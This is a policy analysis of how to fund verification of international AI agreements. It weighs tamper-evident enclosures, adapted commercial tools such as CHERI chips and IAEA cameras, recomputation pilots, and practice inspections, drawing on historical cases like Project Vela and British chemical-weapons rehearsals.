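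A determined state might also avoid the equipment altogether. Baker and colleagues compare a verification system to a chain, because a cheat will choose the part least likely to expose it. An excellent enclosure in a declared data centre does not help detect an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on a single analysis for its claim that open research can detect hidden facilities with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips. Two hidden sites of half that size might escape detection and still share one large training run.

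This limits how much any one grant can achieve. Once a seal is harder to defeat than a hidden site is to build, further spending on the seal is mostly wasted, and the money would be better spent on chip tracking or intelligence work. Current seals and sensors seem a long way from that point. But a funder that pays only for hardware might not notice when they reach it, so it should occasionally pay someone to plan a violation of the whole agreement and report which part looked easiest to evade.

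### If companies build the enclosures anyway

AI developers want to protect their model weights, and Longview reports that they are increasingly interested in hardware security and are hiring for it. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority for public funding because companies will probably develop it to protect their weights. This is the best reason to doubt that all funding aimed at the hostile-state threat is additional. A state trying to steal weights could use some of the same skills as one trying to hide a training run, so a stronger casing would help against both.

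The two customers want different things from the casing. A developer wants to keep thieves out while letting its own engineers in, but the verifier needs to know when those engineers opened the casing and what they did inside. If the developer controls the keys and can reset the alarm, an inspector can learn very little from the casing, even if it protects the developer's weights well. The developer may also prefer to keep the design secret, whereas both parties to an agreement need to examine it.

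A grant could therefore concentrate on what the developer has no reason to buy: keys that neither side controls alone, an alarm that leaves evidence for an inspector, and a published design that both governments can test. Most of this work would be reusable in a commercial enclosure if one appears. If none does, the funder would also have to pay for the casing, and could probably afford a prototype by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

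## Should grants go to adapting commercial tools?

Adapting an existing product ought to be cheaper than inventing one, because the vendor has already paid for most of the engineering. Britain has been trying something similar since 2019 with Digital Security by Design, a programme that paid companies and universities to put a security design called CHERI into real chips. The programme had to deal with a dominant chip designer and customers who weren't asking for the technology. A verification funder would face both problems, even though CHERI doesn't check claims about AI.

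### A gap between hardware and software

Programs find data in a computer's memory using pointers, which are essentially addresses. An ordinary processor doesn't check that a pointer leads where the programmer intended, so an attacker can exploit a mistake to read or overwrite other parts of memory. CHERI replaces pointers with "capabilities", which also limit how much memory the program may reach and what it may do there. If a program sets aside 64 bytes for a message and then tries to read a 65th, the hardware stops it. Memory errors make up around 70% of reported vulnerabilities, according to the *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), which the consultancy RSM wrote for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body behind the programme.

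The Cambridge team was already developing CHERI before 2019. DARPA had supported the team since 2010, and Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, had worked with it since 2014. RSM describes the market failure as a coordination problem. Hardware makers wouldn't build a chip that had no software, programmers wouldn't write software for a chip that didn't exist, and customers didn't know enough about the risks to ask for either.

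This differs from Arrow's argument about information leaking to competitors, because even a company that could keep all the profits from CHERI would have struggled to sell it without software that supported it. If this explanation is right, governments should be able to fund the start of adoption and then stop. AI verification may be stuck in a similar way, since chip-makers have little reason to add features for a treaty that doesn't exist, and governments may not sign a treaty that relies on features chips don't have.

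The diagnosis of a market failure came partly from the industry that stood to benefit. According to *Digital Security by Design Challenge*, a set of slides by the programme's director, Goodacre, UKRI asked British companies in 2018 which problems public money could help solve, and they described a market failure that was keeping new security technology out of products. They may well have been right, but a funder should expect companies to describe their problems in ways that justify a grant.

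The government put £70 million into the programme, and other public bodies later added about £30 million. The largest award, £37.5 million, went to a project led by Arm to build Morello, a prototype computer board with a CHERI processor. Other awards paid for software, academic testing of the design, research into why companies might not adopt it, and demonstrations in industries such as carmaking and utilities. The programme also produced two smaller boards and at least 31 pieces of software. It missed its target of 200 companies giving Morello a positive evaluation, and no CHERI product was on sale when RSM finished its report in July 2025.

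### What the £238 million includes

The programme aimed to attract £117 million of private co-investment. UKRI reported just over £238 million across three categories, excluding a forecast it also gave.

| Category | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Nearly £132 million | Related research that the programme is supposed to have prompted |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on the funded projects, mostly by Arm |
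| Pledged | £4.4 million | Companies' promised share of project costs |
| Follow-on (forecast) | £190 million | Planned spending on bringing the results to market |

Counting all £100 million of public money, that is about £2.40 of private spending per public pound. The average in the 2022 meta-analysis was 7.5 pence, but that is an estimate of how much more companies spent because of a subsidy, whereas UKRI added up what companies spent, whether or not the subsidy caused it.

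If a company has already approved a £2 million project and the government then pays half, the company saves £1 million. Its remaining £1 million counts as co-investment, although the project is no larger than before. A matching requirement is useful for showing that a company has money to contribute, but such a company may be the one that least needs the grant.

Putting a sum in the aligned category also assumes that the spending was additional, because UKRI's definition requires the programme to have "catalysed" it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the 13 sources, and all three have their own reasons to want fewer memory errors.

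Some of the accounting is also rough. The private sources include the CHERI Alliance, a trade association that receives government support. UKRI estimated that companies that tested Morello contributed between £1.7 million and £2.8 million, based on 540 months of staff time at typical salary costs. But several companies known to have invested didn't disclose how much, so total private spending could be higher than £238 million.

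How much of the £238 million in UKRI's accounts was additional depends on what companies would have spent anyway, which can't be determined from the total. If they would have spent half of the accompanying money and nine-tenths of the aligned money anyway, the programme added about £69 million. If all the accompanying money and half the aligned money were additional, it added about £173 million.

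One example of this difficulty is Microsoft, whose engineers worked out how to fit CHERI into small, cheap processors and announced the result in September 2022. RSM calls this "additional research not directly funded by DSbD", but elsewhere links it to Microsoft's involvement in the programme. DSbD deserves little credit if Microsoft would have done the work anyway, but if the programme gave Microsoft the idea or the confidence to proceed, a small amount of public money may have led to DSbD's most useful result.

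### A comparison that could have helped

RSM and UKRI agreed at the start not to use a comparison group, because the programme was so unusual and would have few projects. RSM instead used contribution analysis, which involves setting out the steps by which grants should lead to results and looking for evidence that each step happened. This can show that grants plausibly led to the results, but it is weak evidence about what companies would have done without them. Of the 25 people RSM interviewed for the final evaluation, 21 had received awards.

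RSM also expected rejected applicants to move to other areas of security, which would make them hard to compare with the winners. But if they had abandoned CHERI, that would have been evidence that the grants mattered. Following them up would have cost little. The Austrian survey included 421 rejected companies, and even ten or twenty applicants who narrowly missed funding in the software competitions would have been informative.

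For Arm and Microsoft, the useful evidence would be the budgets and staffing plans they had approved before the programme's announcement in January 2019. UKRI commissioned RSM only in 2020, after work on Morello had begun. A verification funder could require companies to submit such budgets and plans when they apply, while they still have a reason to cooperate.

An evaluator could also compare CHERI with other hardware security designs that had reached a similar stage by 2018 but had no such programme. If companies increased their spending on those designs just as quickly, growing concern about memory errors would explain much of the £132 million. The designs differ, so the comparison would give a range at best, though probably a narrower one than £69 million to £173 million.

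### From phones to microcontrollers

The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard processor design, which phone makers and operating system developers would then adopt. By 2025 UKRI's evaluators thought this unlikely in the medium term. Too much existing software would need changes, and adding CHERI would take engineers' time and chip space away from features that customers had requested. Arm says it is still interested in CHERI and is designing its own technology, which separates parts of a program from each other, to be compatible with it.

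The £37.5 million award paid for a working processor but didn't give Arm enough reason to sell one. A grant to Nvidia for better attestation could also produce a successful prototype that never enters a product.

RISC-V, an open standard for processors that companies can use without a licence from Arm, offered another commercial route. In 2023 the programme paid lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, to make test boards using the small CHERI processor that Microsoft had developed. Three companies, Codasip, SCI Semiconductor and Secqai, then made plans to sell CHERI chips for industrial controllers and other small devices. The programme's managers deserve credit for adding this project four years after the launch, because without it the programme might have had no commercial route.

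SCI had its first chips back from the factory by March 2026, one of its founders announced in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). By September it had orders worth over £2 million and had raised £5 million from investors, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). Its chief executive called demand "overwhelming". Yet SCI had also won £7.7 million of government contracts, nearly four times the value of its orders. The £5 million wasn't entirely private either, because the lead investors were managing money for the Northern Powerhouse Investment Fund II, which the state-owned British Business Bank set up.

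Public support for CHERI more generally has continued. In November 2025 the government announced another £21 million (SecurityBrief UK, *UK invests GBP £21 million to embed CHERI hardware security in tech*, 2025). According to fundsforNGOs (2025), nearly £15 million went to EnSilica, SCI and lowRISC for chips, and £6.1 million to five software projects. In July 2026 UKRI opened a competition for a £7.7 million centre to encourage adoption (UKRI, 2026). The science department, DSIT, is also paying the consultancy PA to run a deployment programme, whose aims include combining demand from priority industries and shaping procurement rules (Ravishankar, *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme*, 2026).

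Goodacre says in the closing slides that the programme overcame the market failure. That seems true of the hardware half, since companies can now buy or license designs that did not exist in 2019. But demand has not yet replaced public money, and UKRI still says that "more work is needed" on adoption. New chips take years to reach customers, so SCI's early orders could grow into a healthy market or remain a small supplement to government contracts.

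The government could have investigated demand earlier. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study of the potential market, came out more than five years after the programme was announced. The equivalent for AI verification would be to ask treaty negotiators, inspectors and data-centre operators what they would accept, before spending £37.5 million on a prototype.

### Cameras and seals for nuclear inspectors

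The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has used adapted equipment for decades. Its inspectors can't be at every site all the time, so it uses cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. In the 1980s the agency relied heavily on pairs of Minolta home-movie cameras, modified to take single frames at intervals and locked in sealed boxes. Its later digital cameras sign each image cryptographically so that inspectors can detect a substitute. Inspectors can review the images on ordinary computers with specialised software.

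One of the agency's seals uses plastic optical fibre, a cheap commercial material. Closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random and leaves a pattern of light that is very hard to reproduce. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with a new photograph taken on the next visit.

National support programmes pay for much of the development. Member states lend the agency experts and give it money, laboratory time and places to test equipment. Germany, for example, supported work on the digital cameras. These states have an advantage over AI funders because they know who will use the equipment, where it will go and roughly what the inspectors need it to do.

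Buying a commercial camera is easier than adapting it for verification. The inspectors have to rule out tampering and the host has to rule out spying, so somebody has to design a tamper-evident housing, protect the signing keys, and pay specialists to try to defeat the whole system. Both sides may also want to take identical units apart. A sensible procedure is to bring several, let the host choose some at random to dismantle, and install one of the others.

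Suppose, for illustration, that a commercial camera costs £400, its housing and secure electronics cost £1,600, and designing the system and trying to break it costs £3 million. If the inspectors need 100 cameras, each one costs £32,000, and the original camera is about 1% of that. If they need 3,000, each costs £3,000. If the other side insists on its own £1 million of tests, the cost per camera rises to £42,000 for an order of 100 and about £3,300 for an order of 3,000. Adaptation is still worthwhile here because nobody has to develop a new lens and image sensor, but the camera's shop price is a poor guide to the budget.

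The home-movie cameras also became a problem when consumers, Minolta's main customers, moved to video and the IAEA had to find a replacement. AI hardware changes faster than cameras did, and a verifier would matter even less to Nvidia as a customer than the IAEA did to Minolta.

The agency's current cameras would suit data centres, according to the 2026 study of chip exports discussed earlier, but they aren't on general sale. A grant could pay for a version that both sides of an AI agreement can buy and examine. This looks like a fairly safe use of adaptation money, since much of the design work is done and an ordinary security-camera company has little reason to finish it.

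### Amodo's pilot in Sheffield

Amodo is trying a similar approach with AI hardware, by adding network taps and recomputation to its rack of Nvidia H200 chips. To verify inference, the pilot compares the rack's answers with a rerun using DiFR, the statistical alternative to proofs that takes less computation. The discrepancies should be larger if the rack used a different or more heavily compressed model than if it used the expected one.

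As of August 2026, Amodo was still building the pilot, and neither Amodo nor Milton had reported any results. No public evidence yet shows how often the system would catch a cheat, how often it would accuse an honest operator, or how much it would slow the rack down. Earlier experiments with DiFR support the recomputation method, but they can't show whether it works with the taps or against someone trying to fool both.

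Whether an operator tolerates the system could depend on how often it raises false alarms. If it checked 10,000 answers a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise ten false alarms daily, and each might require someone to examine confidential records. The designers could require a larger discrepancy before the system raises an alarm, but that would make cheating easier to hide. Useful test results would report the rates of both false alarms and missed cheating at several settings.

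Milton proposes that the AI Security Institute review the pilot and perhaps try to disguise training as inference. He points out that the Institute could do this without funding an outside group. This seems a good use of public money even for a funder who doubts Milton's wider case, because an independent attempt to cheat would mainly take staff time and could reveal that the design needs to change. The agreement should let the Institute publish the result if the pilot fails.

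The pilot could still involve some deadweight, since customers of AI services might pay for the recomputation, though probably not for the taps. Amodo also says that some tools can support several kinds of claim while others suit only one, and it asks governments and companies which claims matter most. Until they answer, a funder should favour parts that would be useful under several agreements, such as the taps and methods for proving that a chip's memory has been wiped.

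### When adaptation is cheaper

Adaptation works best when the commercial product already does most of what is needed and the part that needs special trust is small enough to examine separately. How often the product changes also matters. Suppose adapting a device costs £2 million, plus £1 million for each new generation of chips, while a purpose-built device costs £8 million, plus £250,000 per generation. Adaptation is cheaper until the eighth new generation, or for 12 years if chips change every 18 months. If the product contains secret software that needs another £1 million of testing each time, adaptation stays cheaper for only about five years. These figures are invented, but they show why a funder might ask about the cost of repeated testing before comparing the prices of two prototypes.

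| Component | Likely approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Site cameras | Adapt | Existing sensors are good enough; most of the work is in the housing and keys |
| Taps between servers | Adapt | They can use fairly open, modular network equipment |
| Controllers for seals and sensors | Adapt | Small, memory-safe chips are becoming available |
| Attestation inside an AI chip | Adapt, with the vendor's help | Outsiders can't see or change much of the software |
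| Seals against an intelligence service | Develop | Ordinary customers don't need this level of protection |

CHERI could be useful in the third row. Milton lists it among the British projects relevant to verification, and a memory-safe controller would make it harder to exploit a programming mistake to hack a seal's alarm or steal its keys. The controller wouldn't stop someone from opening the chip in a laboratory, and it wouldn't suit every device. SCI's ICENI chip runs at up to 250 MHz, so a tap using it to handle 100 gigabits per second would have to process 400 bits per clock cycle. The chip's 32-bit processor can't do that, though it could manage the keys while faster equipment handles the traffic.

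### Closed firmware and the vendor's consent

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a device. Much of the firmware on AI chips is secret, so a verifier who adapts one of these chips may be relying on code that neither side's inspectors can read. Attestation can show which version of the firmware is running, but not whether that version can be trusted.

Industry is already working on part of this problem. Caliptra is an open specification for a root of trust, the component that gives a chip its identity and measures the software it starts. It covers ordinary processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. According to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*, the chip technology company Rambus now sells a product that combines an unmodified Caliptra core with defences against some physical attacks.

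Vendors' adoption of Caliptra makes a shared attestation format more likely without a grant, and weakens the case for funding another open specification. But Caliptra's open design covers only the component that measures a chip's firmware. The firmware itself can stay secret, and a published design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. A grant for independent teams to examine how particular AI chips use Caliptra and publish their findings would probably add more than a grant to a vendor that is already adopting it.

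Vendors can also refuse to cooperate. They control the documentation and signing keys, and a routine firmware update could break a verification tool. The CHERI experience suggests that vendors can still refuse even when a funder has paid for development. Without a legal mandate, a funder can ask the vendor to commit to including a successful feature in a product, and hold back part of the grant until the vendor does so. But a vendor with enough paying customers may decline the money.

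The other option is to attach equipment outside the chip, as Amodo is doing. The operator still has to agree, and the equipment gives a less detailed view of what happens inside each server, but the tool relies less on the chip-maker's claims about its own product. A recomputation system may also need the same kind of chip to reproduce an answer closely, in which case both machines could contain the same hidden flaw. Repeating some of the work on another maker's chips would help, although the verifier might have to accept looser matches because the chips' arithmetic would differ more.

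### Paying only for the missing part

The closer a product is to market, the greater the risk that a grant subsidises work the company had already planned. The government has promised to focus CHERI support on companies with "immediate commercial relevance", according to a policy paper quoted by the University of Cambridge. This should improve the programme's success rate but reduce its additionality.

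Wind River, a software company, is a borderline case. According to *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026), it had already adapted its VxWorks operating system to Morello when it won a public contract to adapt it to CHERI on RISC-V. The company clearly had the skills and some interest, so it might have done the second adaptation without the contract. But it might also have waited for a larger market, leaving chip companies without software that their customers need. The contract is easier to defend if it brought the work forward by three years rather than three months.

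A verification funder can reduce the risk by asking vendors to price the commercial product and the verifier's additions separately. If a vendor plans to spend £4 million on attestation for its cloud customers, and an exportable log and an independent inspection would cost another £600,000, the grant should cover only those additions. The vendor will be tempted to move ordinary costs into the budget for the additions, so the funder needs an engineer who can challenge the figures.

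Splitting the payment into stages also helps. Under the competition rules in Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation*, a CHERI chip project can receive up to £1.5 million in the first stage and £3.5 million in the second. Between stages, a verification funder could check whether the vendor had found customers for the feature. If so, the funder could stop funding the commercial work and spend the second payment on testing the feature against attacks by a hostile state.

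## Should grants go to inspection capacity that has no paying customer?

Verifying an agreement takes more than equipment. Somebody has to decide whether an odd reading comes from cheating or a faulty sensor, and inspectors and hosts need to have tested their procedures together beforehand.

No company has much reason to supply this inspection capacity, because its only customer would be an inspectorate created by an agreement that governments may never sign. Even if they did, the inspectorate could hire its own staff and use any published procedures without paying the people who wrote them.

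A grant would therefore displace very little private money. It could displace government money, because governments have paid for this kind of capacity before, sometimes decades before the treaty that used it.

### Project Vela

In 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to assess whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. They expected few problems with explosions in the air or the sea. Underground explosions were much harder to identify because they shake the ground like earthquakes, and the experts had data from only one, a small American test the year before. They agreed on a plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts but not on how many earthquakes a year would still look suspicious enough to need an inspection. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives the Soviet estimate as 20 and the American estimate as 100.

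The experts also worried about who would run the equipment. An explosion first pushes the ground upwards at every distant station, while an earthquake pulls it down at some of them. The Western side pointed out that a host could make one look like the other at most stations by switching a few wires. Network taps in a rival's data centre would raise a similar worry.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did a lot to prevent a full ban, even though the leaders of all three negotiating countries apparently favoured one. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

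The American government had started trying to fix the weakness in 1959. In *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, Berkner, Benioff and colleagues urged it to build sample detection networks without delay and to re-equip the world's existing stations within a year, alone if necessary. That September the Defense Department began what became Project Vela, run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). Funding for Vela Uniform, the part concerned with underground tests, grew from $10 million in its first year to an annual rate of about $66 million in its second. In *Vela Uniform*, Bates (1961) called it the largest earthbound science project in the country. It paid for basic research, new instruments, prototype stations and underground explosions for the stations to record.

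The figures below come from the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). They aren't adjusted for inflation, and each covers something slightly different.

| Period | American funding | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–69 | $202 million in total | Seismology, including building and running large groups of stations |
| 1970 | $31 million | ARPA's seismic research and station development |
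| 1979 | $8 million | The same |
| 1987 | $16 million | The same |
| 1993–96 | $3.3 million a year | Air Force research grants and contracts, mostly for universities |
| 1997 | $8.8 million | Outside research on all the ways of monitoring a test ban |

The $202 million is very roughly $2 billion in today's money, about a hundred times Milton's upper estimate of everything the world has spent on AI verification for international agreements. Hardly any of the later money went to inspection. In 1997 the Department of Energy had a separate budget of $69.6 million for test-ban research, and $0.2 million of it was for developing on-site inspection.

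Seismology had other funders before Vela. After the California earthquake of 1906, the Carnegie Institution of Washington supported the state's investigation and later arranged for a laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. Oil companies used seismic waves to find buried rock. Several groups of seismologists also ran their own stations, essentially independently, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*. But in the late 1950s only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, and most of their records were on paper that outsiders rarely saw. Oil companies had no reason to work out whether a tremor in central Asia was a nuclear test. Vela probably displaced some ordinary earthquake research, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for the seismology needed to verify a test ban.

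One of those parts was a worldwide network of identical seismographs. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, American teams installed the first in 1961 and had 52 working systems by the following year. The US presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic seismology and didn't disclose its full surveillance purpose. The network did benefit science, though. In *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science*, the National Research Council (1969) credited Vela with much of the growth of seismology. Seismological observations were at the time helping geologists test the theory that new sea floor spreads outwards and continents move.

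By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. According to the Seismological Society of America, their work served every later American negotiation on test bans. A computer centre that ARPA set up for seismic data grew into the prototype of the international data centre for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The monitoring capacity may have been necessary for that treaty, but it clearly wasn't sufficient, because negotiators didn't agree the text until 1996, more than 25 years after monitoring had met the US standard of 1963.

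Verification supporters often cite Vela, the American programme to detect nuclear tests, and Amodo names it as an inspiration. Vela is good evidence that waiting for a treaty before building the tools can have serious drawbacks. It is weaker evidence for funding capacity that has no customer, because the American government wanted to know about Soviet tests whether or not it signed a treaty, and test-ban talks had begun almost a year before the programme did. A seismograph can also detect a test from another country, whereas an AI inspector usually has to enter the building.

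### Practising on friendly sites

Britain's practice inspections are a closer match. In the late 1980s diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons under which any member state could demand an inspection of any site in another, including a nuclear weapons factory. The British government wanted to know whether it could prove that such a site held no chemical weapons without revealing nuclear secrets, so it held six practice inspections at its own facilities over two years. A defence minister told Parliament in November 1990 that Britain was the first country to do such practical work and that others had followed (Hansard, 1990).

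The early exercises went badly, but they were useful. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes inspectors who had to argue for each small increase in access and sometimes found that the building they had argued to enter was empty. This usually made them more suspicious and led them to demand more access. Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation, so he had an interest in presenting the programme as a success, but he is fairly frank about this failure.

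The British responded with a procedure called random selective access. At an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors choose any 20% of the bunkers. While staff covered the sensitive parts, the inspectors waited outside and checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about 40 zones and again let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. The inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for.

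Cooper writes that the free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building, which seems too strong. If a cheat had used only one of the 40 zones, inspectors picking eight at random would have had a 20% chance of finding it, less than the 25% needed in the earlier example of deterrence. If the cheat had used five zones, inspectors would still have missed them all about 31% of the time. The procedure works much better against cheating that takes up a lot of space, which is encouraging for AI because a large training run needs thousands of chips.

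Britain presented the results of its practice inspections to the Geneva negotiators in July 1990, in its paper *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). The 1993 convention gave its members the right to demand inspections like those Britain had practised. The practice may have made that right easier for Britain to accept, although nobody can say whether the negotiators would have reached the same result without it.

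The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further, because the two sides were real rivals. The US and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but neither had ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. They agreed to a trial in which each would set off a nuclear device at its own test site while scientists from both countries measured it there. The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

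The Americans wanted to show that their preferred method, CORRTEX, measured yield accurately and revealed nothing else about the weapon. It uses a cable, buried near the device, that gets shorter as the shock wave crushes it. On the day of the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988), but such a quick verdict from the government promoting the method isn't strong technical evidence. The treaty did move to ratification two years later, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the trial and the work that followed with making this possible. Better relations under Gorbachev must have helped too. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

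The speed of the experiment is especially relevant to a funder. The two governments signed the agreement at the end of May 1988 and carried out the first explosion less than three months later. Photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force loading 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the Soviet site in July. Both countries could move this quickly because their weapons programmes had already paid for the test sites, the instruments and hundreds of experienced people. If the US and China wanted a similar experiment on AI chips next summer, they would have plenty of chips and AI engineers but very few people who had ever tried to inspect a data centre against its owner's wishes.

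### The first test sites for AI

Lucid Computing's test site is probably the nearest thing AI has to inspection capacity. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid is fitting verification equipment to two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers will keep doing ordinary work for the institute while the equipment checks claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model they have loaded.

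The operator signs a list of the jobs its chips run, and a separate computer compares the list with readings from the chips, the power supply and the network. The institute's own specialists plan to try to fool the system by faking the chips' reports, falsifying the power readings, opening hidden network routes and tampering with the hardware. Lucid doesn't see their test plan in advance, and the two sides agree before testing starts to publish the results, good or bad. Tests like these provide much better evidence than a company's tests of its own product. The project will last 18 months, and Lucid has so far published its plans but no findings.

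Lucid acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, that the system can't see chips outside the scheme, and that the system isn't good enough for a treaty. Lucid wants to estimate the chips' work from their power use with an error of no more than 10%, but in a cluster of 10,000 chips, a consistent error of that size could hide the work of 1,000. Random errors would largely cancel out over a month, so it matters a lot whether a cheat can push the estimate in one direction.

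The test site also covers only part of what an inspectorate needs. It will produce instruments, records of attacks and a place to practise, but because the operator has agreed to host the equipment, nobody will learn what happens when a host disputes access or keeps inspectors waiting for hours. Lucid cites a progress report in which Amodo rates three tasks that visiting inspectors would do as not on track: physical security, audits and checking installed network taps.

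A series of practice inspections could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Suppose ten inspectors and ten hosts each spend four weeks on an exercise, including preparation and write-up. Six exercises would take about ten person-years. At £150,000 per person-year, they would cost about £1.5 million, the top of the staff estimate for designing a tamper-evident enclosure. The hosts should sometimes hide a training run, without telling the inspectors which exercises include one, so that the funder learns whether the procedure catches cheating as well as whether it protects secrets.

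Milton proposes that the British government build this capacity through a verification team in the AI Security Institute. The team would do its own research, fund outside groups and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre for experts on how states attack computers. It could practise in the data centres of the government's AI Growth Zones or on Isambard, a national supercomputer, and hold joint experiments with other governments in 2027. A government team would have advantages over a charity's because it could use classified knowledge of attacks and its members would already be in government if negotiations began. But ministers could reassign it if something more urgent came up.

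A philanthropist should ask whether the government was about to fund such a team anyway. There was little sign of this in autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the named items in the government's October plan at £621 million, including £165 million for biosecurity, £18 million for a chip-design academy and £15 million for a prize. None of the items is specifically for verification. A philanthropist could test the government's plans by offering to pay for the first two exercises if the Institute sent staff to both. A refusal would suggest that the government isn't planning its own exercises and is less likely to use the results of these.

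### Can domestic audits pay for it?

The case for funding any of this depends on what verification would change. Trager (2025) argues in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that safety research alone may not make competing developers safer. Suppose a developer tests each new model for ten weeks, and researchers find a way to get the same assurance in four. The developer could keep testing for ten weeks and release a safer model, but in a race it might release the model six weeks sooner instead. If developers could verify that their rivals were also keeping the safety gain, they would have less reason to trade it for speed. This is a reason to think verification could be valuable, but not evidence that governments would agree to it or that a particular grant would help.

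Trager separates checking a system you control from checking one somebody else controls. He also expects domestic and foreign checks to work differently. Companies that supply computing power could act as intermediaries for domestic regulators, as banks do in finance, but a verifier checking a foreign system has to get its evidence from a party it can't command.

Illinois and California adopted laws on AI audits in 2026, and in September of that year Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host outside evaluators. These laws and pledges could create paid domestic work for people familiar with developers' systems, which would weaken the claim that nobody else will pay for inspection capacity. How much they would weaken it depends on how similar that work is to the inspections that grants would fund.

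| | Domestic audit | Inspection between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Who lets the inspector in | A company, because of a law or its own promise | A government that can refuse |
| Who might be cheating | The company | The company and its government together |
| What the inspector checks | Mostly models and the company's safety procedures | Mostly where the chips are and what work they did |
| What happens after a violation | A regulator or court can act | The other state has to decide how to respond |

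Some skills from domestic audits would carry over to international inspections. An auditor who has spent two years inside American data centres would know what normal records look like and where an operator could hide something, and could be very useful on an American team visiting a Chinese site. But the auditor would have no practice dealing with a hostile host, and China would be very unlikely to accept someone on an American developer's payroll as a neutral inspector. Audit money also won't pay for seals that can withstand an intelligence service, since a regulator with legal powers can usually rely on simpler evidence.

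Pledges are also an unreliable source of income. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which covers research on AI and hacking, found that most independent researchers get access to the best models only on terms that the developers can withdraw. Some jurisdictions are requiring developers to give access, but mainly to regulators and the evaluators they choose. A group that relied entirely on voluntary access to train its inspectors could lose its practice sites after one embarrassing report.

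A funder could treat audits as it would a commercial product and pay only for what they don't cover. If a firm already trains auditors to examine data-centre records, a grant could add a course on tampering, a month at a site like Lucid's and a place in a practice inspection, but it shouldn't pay the auditors' ordinary salaries. This would be cheaper than setting up a separate corps of treaty inspectors, and the trainees would have real work between exercises.

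### Keeping skills and instruments usable

People who train for inspections that never happen will forget what they learned or find other jobs. Seismology had this problem within ten years of Vela's start. In 1969 the National Research Council warned that the programme was cutting its support for basic research just as the field had built an excellent group of specialists, and urged the country not to let them disperse. Funding was unstable again in the 1990s, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part in the Air Force's university programme. A large grant that ends suddenly can therefore waste much of what it paid for.

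Countries still need to practise for inspections after they sign a treaty. By June 1999 Britain had received 28 routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet it was still rehearsing for inspections that another state might demand at short notice (Hansard, 1999). Britain has also prepared for inspections that no treaty requires. The UK government (2010) told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that in 2007 it had begun working with Norway on an instrument that could identify radioactive sources without revealing secret measurements, and on ways to let outsiders into sensitive sites.

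The cost of keeping a team ready depends on how soon it will be needed. Suppose eight people cost £1.2 million a year, and exercises and new equipment cost another £800,000. If the chance of an agreement is 10% each year, the average wait is ten years and the team costs £20 million before it does any real work. If the chance is 25%, the average wait is four years and the cost is £8 million. At 2%, the cost is £100 million. If a new inspectorate could train its own people in two years, the funder would be spending this money to have inspectors ready two years sooner.

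Saving two years could matter a great deal if a crisis made an agreement suddenly possible, because governments might lose interest while they waited. But no funder should commit to waiting indefinitely. It could pay for five years, at a cost of £10 million, and renew the grant only if governments had moved closer to negotiating. If the chance of an agreement were 10% each year, the chance of one within those five years would be about 41%. If the team spent half its time on audits and charged for that time, the funder's annual cost would fall from £2 million to £1.4 million.

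Instruments become outdated faster than skills. Even simple, successful equipment eventually needs new money. For example, a National Academies panel recommended digital recorders for about 50 of the stations in the worldwide seismograph network. AI chips change every year or two, so a stock of taps and sensors bought in 2027 could be nearly useless by 2032. A funder can avoid most of this waste by buying only what each exercise needs and publishing the designs.

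Procedures should last much longer. Random selective access doesn't depend on any particular technology, and a data-centre operator could already let inspectors freely choose one rack in five. Records of the exercises would show which racks the operator tried to keep off the list, how long it took to cover the sensitive equipment and what the inspectors still managed to learn. A new team could use these records even if everyone from the original one had left.

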